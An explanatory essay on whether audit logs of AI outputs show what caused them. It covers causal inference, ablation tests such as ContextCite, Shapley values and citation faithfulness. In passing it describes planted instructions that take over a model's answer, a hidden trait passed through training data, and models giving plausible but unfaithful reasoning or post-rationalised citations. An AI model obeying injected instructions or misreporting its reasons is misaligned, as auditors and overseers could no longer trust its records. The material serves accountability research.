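# Whether the recorded factors behind an AI output are what caused it

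## What is recorded about an AI output, and what it means for a factor to drive it

An AI audit record, or log, is the information an organisation stores about one output of an AI system: the inputs, the documents a search tool fetched, the model version, the automated checks that ran, the tools the model called, and often a passage in which the model gives its reasons. Engineers use these records to find faults. Auditors, regulators and customers often want to know why the system made a particular decision. To learn that from a log, they have to infer that a recorded factor helped produce the output. The safety of that inference and the ways to check it depend a good deal on the kind of factor.

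In a hypothetical example, an online shop has a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act on the results. A customer requests an $80 refund on an order, and the agent approves it. The shop has two refund rules, one that allows gold-tier customers 60 days and one that allows everyone else 30 days. Its retrieval system selects the rule based on the customer's tier, but the text of the rules never mentions tiers. The record of the approval has six entries.

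| Entry | What the record holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Order's age | 40 days | application code, reading the order database |
| Customer's tier | gold | application code, reading the customer database |
| Refund rule | "Refund orders up to 60 days after purchase" | the retrieval system |
| Model version | the name of the model that replied | the model provider's response |
| Refund-limit check | $80 against a limit of $200: "passed" | a fixed rule in code |
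| Stated reasoning | "The order is 40 days old, inside the 60-day window. The customer is a valued gold member and the amount is small, so I am approving the refund." | the language model |

### What each entry certifies

The recorded order age and customer tier show only that application code read those values at that moment, not that the databases were right or that the values reached the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of naming rules for logging model calls that still has "Development" status, require the type of operation and the provider's name. Because the model's input messages, output messages and system instructions are opt-in fields, a shop could follow the conventions without keeping a copy of the prompt. The conventions also include warnings about sensitive content in these fields and let logging tools filter or truncate them.

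For a retrieval step, OpenTelemetry has fields for the search query and the documents returned, which its example lists as identifiers with scores such as 0.95. Such an entry shows that the search returned the document. The search computes the score before the model reads the document, so the score doesn't measure how much the model used the text. An identifier also doesn't preserve the text. If a shop rewrites its refund rule next month, the old record will point to the new wording.

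The conventions also distinguish the model that the application requested (such as "gpt-4") from the version that produced the response ("gpt-4-0613"). They recommend logging the second but don't require it. For the limit check, "passed" means that code compared $80 with $200 and found $80 smaller.

The remaining entry is the model's stated reasoning. A reader can confirm from the log that the model generated this text during the run, but not that the text accurately describes how the model reached its decision. This is the only entry that reads as an explanation of why the model behaved as it did, and the model itself wrote it.

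Practitioners' guidance tends not to separate what is recorded about an output from what drove it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, sensibly argues that a stored prompt and answer are only a transcript, and that an audit trail should also show who asked, which data the system retrieved, which controls were in force, and which model and configuration were active. It presents such a trail as the way to answer "How did this answer happen?" The trail is enough for ISACA's own example, in which an assistant reveals executive pay to somebody without clearance, because the auditor wants to know whether a control ran. It would not show which of several retrieved files shaped the answer.

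Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) go further in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, turning logs into explanations automatically. Their software converts an application's logs into a graph of what the system did, then uses the graph to write an explanation for a rejected credit-card applicant or for parents whose child missed a school place. This looks fairly safe in the school case, because schools set the ranking criteria, the system applies them, and the logged criterion comes close to being the reason for the decision. But Huynh and colleagues describe their audit trails as exposing the processes that surround a "black-box" model, and in the refund case the model itself makes the decision.

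*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, together with reasoning traces that include "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". Most of these are events, which software can store as they happen. But someone has to establish what influenced a decision, so a log entry about influence records a claim, most likely the model's own.

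### Complete, untampered, causally faithful

A record can be good in three ways. It is complete if nothing relevant is missing. It has integrity if nobody has altered it. It is causally faithful to the degree that the factors it presents as drivers actually made the difference to the output and it omits no driver of comparable influence.

Completeness is the one with the clearest measures. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from an agent that calls a database. The log shows the call but omits the query and the data that came back, so the log covers the action without letting anyone reconstruct it. They define two quantities to separate these cases:

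- Action Coverage Rate = policy-relevant actions with at least one field in the record ÷ all policy-relevant actions
- Record Fidelity = the average, over the covered actions, of (required fields in the record ÷ required fields)

Suppose the refund run contains three policy-relevant actions (the order lookup, the rule search and the payment) and that reconstructing each one takes four fields (the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the time). A log with only names and times has a coverage rate of 3/3 = 1 and a fidelity of 2/4 = 0.5. A log missing only the text of the retrieved rule has the same coverage and a fidelity of (1 + 0.75 + 1)/3, or about 0.92. Adding that text raises fidelity to 1.

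Nian and colleagues count a field as required if an auditor needs it to reconstruct the action's "externally meaningful effect". For the payment, that means $80 going to this customer at this time. Both measures concern what the action did in the world, so a perfect score would leave open what produced it. A shop could score 1 on both with an agent that approves every refund request, and the record of this refund could look the same as one from a more selective agent.

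Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a trace records what each step did, but an auditor has to infer what the step relied on. They take this point from *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026), which grades every dependency link in an agent's run by how we know about it. A link can be observed in the trace, declared through added logging, or inferred under an assumption. A match between the order number in the payment call and the one in the customer's message is about as close to an observed link as the refund record is likely to offer. The link from the 60-day rule to the decision to approve would normally be declared or inferred.

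Protecting a record from unnoticed changes is largely a matter of engineering. Nian and colleagues rank records from level 0, where anyone can change an entry unnoticed, through append-only storage (level 1) and entries linked by cryptographic hashes (level 2), to digital signatures that outsiders can verify (level 3). The top level appears to add little delay. In their test, a layer that intercepted each tool call, checked it against policy and wrote a signed, hash-linked record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, though some of the same researchers built the tool. Few systems seem to keep such records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found little reporting of tamper-evident records. It also distinguishes a record's protection against modification from its origin, meaning how it was produced. This distinction matters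 for a model's stated reasoning, because a signature proves that nobody has edited the reasoning since it was signed, but not that it was true when the model wrote it.

None of the three properties guarantees another. The refund log could be complete and signed even if the customer's threat to post a bad review caused the approval and appears only in the stored prompt, not in the recorded reasoning. If the 60-day rule caused the approval, as recorded in the reasoning, the log would be causally faithful even if half its timestamps were missing and an administrator had later edited it by hand.

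### What it means for a factor to drive an output

Justifying an output is different from causing it. The 60-day rule justifies the refund even if the agent paid no attention to it, and the threat of a bad review might cause the refund without justifying it. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Some audit tools deliberately look for the documentary basis of an action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. An auditor who asks which policy governed the cancellation should arrive at a line in the airline's rules, while one who asks where the reservation number came from should arrive at the customer's request. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that such traces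 concern the visible history and are distinct from causal attribution inside the model.

A factor drives an output if changing the factor would change the output, or at least how likely it was. The basic way to find out is an intervention, which means changing one factor on purpose, holding other chosen factors fixed, and seeing what happens. For example, the shop could set the order's age to 70 days, keep the customer's message, the tier and the model version the same, and rerun the request. Changing the age from 40 days to 45 keeps the order inside the window and may well change nothing, while 70 days puts it outside. The question of whether the age mattered is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an alternative age.

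A counterfactual is about whether the agent would have approved this particular refund, on this occasion, if the order had been 70 days old. Reruns don't quite answer that, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. If 10 of 100 reruns at 70 days end in approval, the shop learns an approval rate but not whether this refund would have been approved. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in using "counterfactual" only for a comparison that changes one variable and keeps the case and the random draws the same.

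Then there is the route that an influence takes. The total effect of a factor is the whole change in the outcome when somebody alters the factor and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through later steps. The customer's tier shows how far apart the two can be (the numbers are invented):

1. With the tier at gold, the agent approves 96 of 100 reruns.
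2. With the tier at standard and the retrieval system free to respond, the search returns the 30-day rule and approvals drop to 6. The total effect of the tier is 90 percentage points.
3. With the tier at standard but the 60-day rule held in place, approvals stand at 94. The direct effect is 2 points.

The other 88 points come through the retrieved rule. Mahale credits the idea of a direct effect to Robins and Greenland and its formal definition to Pearl, and applies the same subtraction to single steps of an agent's run, holding each later step fixed at what it actually did. A step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, purely because it changed what a later step did. The direct effect and the effect through later steps can also work in opposite directions. In Mahale's example, a retrieved document directly favours approval but also causes a later checking step to object.

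### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The refund agent's reasoning is convincing because it cites the right window, does the comparison correctly and reaches a decision most managers would endorse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. They contrast it with faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they write, it may be the worst-case scenario.

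*Causal* faithfulness, as defined above, is narrower than their notion. It requires only that the displayed factors made the difference to the output, not a full account of the computation in between.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. When staff read a sample of records and confirm that the reasoning makes sense, they are therefore measuring plausibility. Showing that people work better with the explanations than without them doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be meaningless as an account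 of the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) even calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because every explanation simplifies, so somebody can always find a case where it departs from the model. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which task and on which inputs. A shop might learn, for example, that its agent's reasoning is a dependable account of its decisions on late returns but a poor one on damaged goods.

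### Four ways a record can mislead

Suppose the shop does the experiments and finds out what drove the approval. The record could be misleading in any of four ways, depending on what actually drove the approval behind the same six entries.

- It shows a factor that had no influence. The reasoning cites the order's age, and the agent would have approved at 400 days.
- It omits a factor that did have influence. Someone had added a line to the system instructions that morning, telling the agent to avoid arguments over small sums, and the shop had never switched on the opt-in field that would have stored it.
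- It gives the right factors the wrong weight. The reasoning leads with the 60-day window and mentions the small amount almost as an afterthought, yet raising the amount to $180 stops far more approvals than moving the order outside the window.
- It gives the right factor the wrong route. The reasoning presents gold membership as grounds for goodwill, when the tier acted almost entirely by selecting which rule the agent got to read.

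The last of these matters when the shop tries to change something, even though the record names a factor that did affect the output. Suppose a manager reads the reasoning, decides that loyalty should not affect refunds, and instructs the agent to ignore the customer's tier. On the invented numbers above, that instruction can remove at most the 2 points of direct effect. The other 88 points remain because the retrieval system still gives gold customers the 60-day rule.

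## Why a log by itself does not show what caused an output

### Two refund systems with the same log

Two hypothetical shops each use a refund system much simpler than the agent above. The first shop's age system approves a refund whenever the order is under 30 days old, whoever placed it. The second shop's tier system approves a refund whenever the customer is gold-tier, however old the order is. At both shops, gold members request refunds through an app button that disappears on day 30, while standard customers mail a paper form that takes at least 30 days to reach the system. So in 1,000 logged requests at each shop, every order under 30 days old came from a gold member, and every older order came from a standard customer.

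| Request | Age system | Tier system | Times in each log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, under 30 days | approves | approves | 600 |
| Standard, 30 days or more | refuses | refuses | 400 |
| Gold, 30 days or more | refuses | approves | 0 |
| Standard, under 30 days | approves | refuses | 0 |

The two systems' logs match line for line, and both may be complete and signed. A reader of either log could reasonably write "approved because the order was recent", but that would be true of only one of the systems.

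The shops could tell the two systems apart by submitting a 45-day-old order from a gold member, which the age system would refuse and the tier system would approve. Another million requests through the same button and form would not help, because the bottom two rows of the table would stay at zero.

Even that test does not fully identify the system's rule, because two more rules fit the log. The system might approve only if the order is recent *and* the customer is gold, or it might approve if *either* is true. A system that refuses the 45-day order could be following the age rule or the "and" rule. Telling those apart takes another test, such as a 10-day-old order from a standard customer. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives the general count. If the data contain no noise, exactly 2^m yes-or-no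 rules fit them perfectly, where m is the number of input combinations that never occur. Two missing combinations leave four rules, and ten would leave 1,024.

They also prove a lower bound on the error of any method that learns only from such data. In the worst case, the method's expected error rate under interventions is at least half the disagreement rate between the two most different rules that fit the data, however long the log is. The age and tier rules disagree on two of the four rows, or 50%, so anyone guessing the rule from the log should expect, in the worst case, to be wrong on at least 25% of the rows.

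The same thing happens with trained networks. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of coloured three-digit numbers in which each digit's hue tracked its size, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from what the shapes implied on 26% of edits, the same rate as labels based purely on colour.

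To decide between hypotheses, the method picks edits on which the remaining ones disagree, and it needed 13.6 edits per picture on average. Its guarantee holds only if the right hypothesis is on the list at the start. When a network bypassed a unit that every hypothesis relied on, some of the method's certificates were invalid without any warning, although 20 extra random edits exposed 69% of the invalid ones. A shop would have a similar problem if it considered only age and tier as possible causes while its agent was reacting to the customer's tone.

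### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, which roughly correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. For the refund systems they would be:

- Seeing: how often does the system approve orders under 30 days old?
- Doing: how often would it approve if somebody set the order's age to 45 days?
- Imagining: it approved this order at 10 days, so would it have approved the same order at 45?

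A log of ordinary operation, however long, holds observational data. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses an invented drug to show how badly such data can mislead. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if no one did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant people get high blood pressure. So most of the people who took the drug would have done fairly well without it.

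Their causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this point. It applies to structural causal models, which are sets of equations that determine each variable from other variables and from background factors outside the model. If a model has finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no feedback loops, the answers at one level almost never settle the questions at a higher level. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

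Software is not chosen at random, so the exceptions could apply to it. Bareinboim and colleagues mention deterministic relationships as one way they can arise, and a language model with a fixed random seed is deterministic or close to it. But the exceptions affect only the step from doing to imagining. A reader who infers causes from a log is taking the step from seeing to doing, which has no exceptions. For every model, there is another that generates exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

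The theorem still allows people to learn about causes from logs if they also have outside knowledge. If the shop's engineers know that the customer's tier never reaches the code that decides, they can rule it out as a direct influence. They know this from the code and could not have learned it from any number of log entries. Bareinboim and colleagues quote "no causes-in, no causes-out", an adage from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

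### A log that fixes the output completely

An engineer might object that this applies to patients, whose biology we can't inspect, but not to software. Suppose the record includes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the entire context, the random seed and the code that ran. Together these determine the output, which seems to rule out a hidden cause. This is a good objection, and Bareinboim and colleagues accept its main premise, that someone who knows every mechanism in a system can compute the answer to any causal question about it.

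A record can contain enough to determine an output without showing which factors made the difference. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, requires a cause to be minimal, meaning that if any part is removed, what remains is not a cause. Without that requirement, he notes, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing also causes it. A complete record of the fire would include the cigarette, the sneeze and everything else happening in the forest. Similarly, the weights, context and seed were jointly enough to produce the refund, but they would have been enough whether the agent relied on the order's age, the customer's tier or the spelling of the customer's name.

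To find which part mattered, somebody has to change one and work out the result. For the age system, reading one line of code is enough. Nobody can tell from reading billions of weights what the model would output for a 45-day-old order, so the practical method is to run the model on one. The complete record makes that experiment possible, which is an advantage over an ordinary log, but the causal information comes from the altered run.

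A log that omits the model's internal states can also miss differences in how the model reached the same answer. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, built small networks whose arithmetic had to pass through two recorded states. Given the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 1, a network normally goes through states 4 and 5 and answers 5. When Belay reran it with the 4 replaced by 12, the next state became 13. The answer was still 5, because the last step keeps only the remainder after division by 8. The prompt, the answer and the random draws used to word the report were the same in both runs, so a log of only those three would not distinguish them. These are toy models that Belay designed to behave this way. In transformers trained only to give the right answer, his probes failed to find a comparable state.

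### Running the case again

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl explains that controlled experiments cannot settle what would have happened to a particular person, because we can't go back and withhold a drug from patients who have already received it. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a randomised trial in which a treatment has no effect on the survival rate. The trial fits a model in which the treatment does nothing to anybody, but it also fits one in which the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half. If a patient took the treatment and died, she would have died anyway under the first model, but would certainly have lived without it under the second.

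The counterfactual is out of reach for the patient, but the shop can come close to it for this particular refund by resetting the agent and rerunning the request with the same random draws. Serving hardware can still introduce small variations. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports Tim Maudlin's criticism that Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals is unjustified. The distinction does become small for software that somebody can reset.

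How much a rerun helps depends on which of the original conditions the shop can still restore. It may no longer have access to the model version, or the order database may have changed since. If the decision came at the end of a conversation, the customer might have replied differently to a different message, and the shop can't find out what they would have said.

### When two factors are each enough

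A rerun can be used to check whether the output would have changed without a factor, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. This test gives the wrong answer about what caused the output in two kinds of case that philosophers have debated for decades, and both occur in AI systems.

One problem is overdetermination, where several factors are each enough to produce the output. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either would have burned down the forest. Similarly, a customer's file might contain an instruction to approve any request, while the order is also inside the refund window. The agent would still approve the refund if the instruction were deleted or if the order were 70 days old, but would refuse it if both were changed. An auditor who removes one factor at a time would report that neither had any influence. Retrieved documents that repeat one another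 create the same problem. Checking every combination soon takes many tests, since ten factors have 1,024 subsets, though only 45 pairs.

In pre-emption, one factor produces the output and stops a backup from doing so. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, but nearly everyone would say that her throw broke it.

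A shop could create this situation by adding a fixed rule that approves every refund under $100 and sending the agent only the requests that the rule has not approved. The rule approves the $80 refund. Without the rule, the agent would have read the request and approved it, so by the but-for test the rule did not cause the approval, even though the agent never ran.

Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" to handle such cases, and Halpern's 2015 version is the simplest. A factor is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

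1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a different value for the factor, and a set of other variables (possibly empty) held at the values they actually had, such that the outcome would not have occurred.
3. No smaller part of the factor meets the first two conditions.

For the shortcut, let R be 1 if the rule approves, G be 1 if the agent approves, and A be 1 if the refund goes out, so that A = R or G. The agent acts only when R = 0. In the actual run, R = 1, G = 0 and A = 1.

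- Setting R to 0 and letting everything else respond makes G = 1, so A is still 1. The but-for test finds nothing.
- Setting R to 0 and holding G at its actual value of 0 makes A = 0. The rule is therefore a cause.
- The agent's readiness to approve is not a cause, because with R at 1 the refund goes out whatever the agent is like.

Holding G in place is the same operation that isolated the direct effect of the customer's tier. It also requires knowing that the agent did not run on this occasion, which the shop can learn from the log but not from a plain rerun. Halpern stresses that verdicts depend on which variables the model includes. If the rock-throwing model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy look alike. The model must also include whose rock hit to distinguish them. Similarly, a log that shows only that the rule was on, the agent was available and the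 refund went out cannot show whether the shortcut or its backup caused the refund.

The definitions disagree about overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions let the tester suppose that the lightning never struck, so the match and the lightning each count as a cause. In the 2015 version, the tester can only hold other variables at their actual values, so the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is part of it.

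There is no consensus on which definition is best. Hitchcock (2007) judged none of the many attempts to deal with these cases "entirely satisfactory", and Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition both violate a principle that a good theory should respect. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one. The philosophers agree on what happens in these cases and disagree about what to call a "cause", so an auditor can probably avoid most of the dispute by reporting what happened when each factor was absent alone and when they were absent together.

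### Causes that lie in training

Some causes act months before the output is produced. If the refund agent is lenient because its developer trained it on transcripts from a generous call centre, the log of an individual refund contains at most the name of the model version. Rerunning the agent with an altered request won't isolate that influence either, because the transcripts affected the weights, which stay the same in every rerun.

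Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that such a cause can be hard to spot even with access to the training data. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number, then trained a "student", a copy of the same underlying model, on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model picked owls about 12% of the time, and the student picked them more than 60% of the time. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no such increase. The effect also did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that it does not depend on any meaning another reader could find in the numbers.

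An auditor could store all of those number sequences and find no mention of owls. Cloud and colleagues could identify the cause because they intervened on training: they trained comparison students and varied the teacher. Few organisations that deploy a commercial model could afford to repeat that, and most never see the training data.

Where the training data are public, a search can at least find text that resembles the output. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the trillions of words used to train the institute's open models for passages that match parts of a model's response word for word. The tool's developers warn against treating a match as a cause of the output. A model could have learned a common phrase from any of thousands of documents, or put it together without needing the document that the tool displays. In the owl experiment, by contrast, the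 training data did cause the answer "owl", but a search for matching text would find nothing.

### Tracing data flows without explaining the model

There is a reasonable argument that accountability doesn't need most of this. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording how data move through a chain of connected systems before and after a decision, and who runs each part. They define accountability as working out who is responsible for an occurrence and who owes an explanation for it. They argue that the law usually requires information about the organisations involved, what is happening with the data at a high level, and the risks of using the system, but not necessarily about how the internals work.

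For many failures, a data trail is surely enough. Suppose the agent refused a refund because a delivery company's feed gave the wrong date. A trail from the feed to the order database to the agent shows which organisation supplied the error, and the customer may not care how the model weighed it. If a complete trail shows that a document never reached the agent, directly or through another component, it also rules out the document's contents as a cause of the decision. The trail is much weaker evidence that a document did affect the decision, because a model can receive a document without using it.

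Singh and colleagues present decision provenance as a complement to research on models, and say it shows investigators where to start a deeper inspection. They don't claim that a log by itself shows what caused an output. They do expect provenance to help identify which system caused a harm, which seems reasonable when a faulty component feeds a predictable one. But if the system is a language model that received 20 inputs, the log shows only which model and inputs were involved, and investigators still have to run experiments to find out which inputs caused the output.

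The trail from an output back to its causes may also stop early. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the recommendation code that the social network X has published, about 615,000 lines, and tried to work back from the timeline users see towards whatever produced each decision. At 13 points, the running code depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and X's growing use of its own language model, Grok, made inspection harder.

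Bekavac and Mayer also found code from 2023 that the live system no longer reaches. It contains 36 references to parameters that do not affect what users now see, but this became clear only through a separate check of which code the system could reach.

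## Testing whether inputs and retrieved documents shaped the output

A log can show that a document reached the model. To find out whether the document affected the output, a tester can remove it, run the request again and compare the outputs. Researchers call this ablation, and most current tests of inputs and retrieved documents are versions of it. They differ mainly in how much they remove at once and how they turn the results into a score for each document.

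### Removing one document at a time

The simplest test is leave-one-out ablation. The tester measures how likely the original output is with the full context, then deletes one document and measures again. The drop in likelihood is that document's score. The tester then restores the document and repeats the process for each of the others, so ten documents require 11 measurements.

If the software exposes the probabilities that the model assigns to words, the tester can feed the original answer back in and see how likely the model was to write it. Otherwise, the tester has to generate new answers and compare them. Comparing is easy for a refund agent that either approves or refuses, given enough reruns to estimate a rate, but harder for a paragraph of text, since a new version may say the same thing in different words.

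### Removing random subsets

Leave-one-out gets expensive when the tester wants a score for every sentence in a long context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sentences at once:

1. Toss a coin for each sentence in the context to decide whether to keep it.
2. Measure the probability p that the model gives its original response from the sentences that remain, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which unlike p has no upper or lower limit.
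3. Repeat with fresh coin tosses, typically 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds by adding up one weight for each sentence present. The fitting method pushes most of the weights to zero.

The weights are the scores. In one example, 32 reruns were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the number of reruns needed grows mainly with how many it depends on.

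On summarisation and question-answering tasks with two small models, removing the sentences ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the probability of the response more than removing the ones other methods picked. One such method used the model's attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each earlier word. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

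Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on outputs whose cause they knew. They planted an instruction in the context and kept the cases where it took over the model's answer. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked one such instruction first in 90 of 91 cases. On Phi-3-mini, it ranked the planted text first 85% to 90% of the time, depending on the type of attack.

### Shapley values and redundant documents

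Suppose the refund agent's search returns two documents, the refund rule and a help-centre page, and both state the 60-day window. The agent approves with probability 0.9 if it is given at least one of them, and 0.1 if it is given neither. The table compares this with a case where the agent needs both documents, perhaps because one gives the window and the other gives the date it starts from.

| Documents in the context | Probability of approval if either is enough | Probability of approval if both are needed |
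|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refund rule only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Help-centre page only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Leave-one-out score of each** | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Shapley value of each** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When either document alone is enough to produce the output, each gets a leave-one-out score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, although deleting both lowers the output's probability by 0.8. This is the overdetermination problem from the previous section.

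The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game, handles this better. A document's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the probability when the documents are added to an empty context one at a time, taken over every possible order. If the refund rule comes first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a change of 0.8. If it comes second, the change is 0. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.4, as is the help-centre page's. The two values add up to 0.8, the total effect of the documents.

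But the Shapley values are also 0.4 each when the agent needs both documents. A shop that wants to stop these approvals would have to delete both documents if either is enough, but only one if both are needed, and the Shapley values are the same in both cases. An interaction term distinguishes them. It is the probability of approval with both documents, minus the probabilities with each one alone, plus the probability with neither. This gives −0.8 when either document is enough and +0.8 when both are needed. Shapley values also shrink as the number of copies grows. With eight interchangeable copies, each would get 0.1, which might look unimportant in a ranked list.

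ContextCite's linear model is also inaccurate here. When it is fitted to the four probabilities in the "either is enough" column, without the push towards zero, it gives each document the same positive weight. It therefore predicts that removing one document lowers the probability of approval from about 0.96 to 0.75, but the probability actually stays the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear assumption to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few ablations and checking whether the fitted model predicts their results.

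Calculating exact Shapley values requires the probability for every subset of documents, which means 1,024 measurements for ten documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents and describes the computation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also assumes that the documents are independent, but calls this unrealistic because documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap.

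*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed by changing what it measures. A language model scores how well each source supports each key point of the answer, and the method divides credit for that support among the sources. A document that the answering model did not use can therefore receive a high value, so a log that stored these values as "influence" would mislabel them.

### How often documents repeat one another

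*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common redundancy is in two sets of questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one set, 19.5% of the questions had a required fact stated just as fully in another passage, outside the one the benchmark marked as evidence. In the other set, where a search tool had already picked candidate passages for relevance, the figure was 28%. A language model did the original labelling. Two human reviewers mostly agreed with it on a sample, and the errors they found suggest that the true rates are somewhat higher.

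The answer to one question is that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark points to a chart on page 7, but the number also appears in a sentence on that page and in both a chart and the prose on page 34.

Yuan and colleagues then covered passages with grey boxes and asked the questions again. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had correctly answered 32 questions whose key fact appeared more than once. It still got 94% of them right with the marked passage covered, but only 53% with every known copy covered. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked passage was covered but became wrong when every known copy was. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and the researchers picked questions where a copy was present. Even so, random boxes of the same area changed far fewer answers (3.7% to 10.1%).

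They also ran ContextCite on a text model. When a fact had a copy, the marked passage scored about a third as high as it did for facts without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0.

One remedy is to find all the copies of a fact and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in a passage, search for other passages that might state it, and check each one before covering it. This achieved 78% of the extra effect of covering every copy annotators had marked. Covering every passage that contained the key number removed the answer at least as reliably, but it covered three times the area, and only 27% of the extra passages were real copies.

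Removing every copy of a fact from the documents shows whether the answer depended on that fact. It doesn't show which copy the model used, and Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of masks could show this. If the fact is a number, a tester could change it in one copy and see which number appears in the answer, but the model may treat documents that contradict each other differently from documents that agree.

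### Correct citations and faithful ones

Many systems print citations next to their answers, but a cited document may not have influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the document was in the model's context and had a causal effect on the statement.

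Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model almost certainly learned the answer in training, and it may have written "Berlin" first and then looked for a document that agreed. They call this post-rationalisation. A reader cannot detect it by checking the citation against the document, because the answer is the same either way.

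They tested for it in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations:

1. The model answered questions from a set of real web searches, using five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it onto the end of a different document.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document in the context and checked whether the model now cited it for that phrase.

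The pasted phrases averaged two to four tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), too short to support anything by themselves. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues describe these results as showing that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, a stronger claim than the design supports. The 57% is the rate at which planted phrases misled one model, so it is little evidence of how many of that model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also concerns only how the model chooses citations, and a model could take an answer from the right document and then attach a second citation by matching words.

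*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeated the test with tighter controls and found lower rates. In 14.0% of cases on the same collection of search questions, four pasted words caused its baseline model to cite a relevant passage it had not cited before. Across four datasets, that rate ranged from 2.9% to 14.8%. Three other models had rates between 12.8% and 14.7% on the search questions. The prompt and scoring were the same for every dataset, so the paper attributes the spread to the data and advises against quoting a rate from one dataset as a property of a model.

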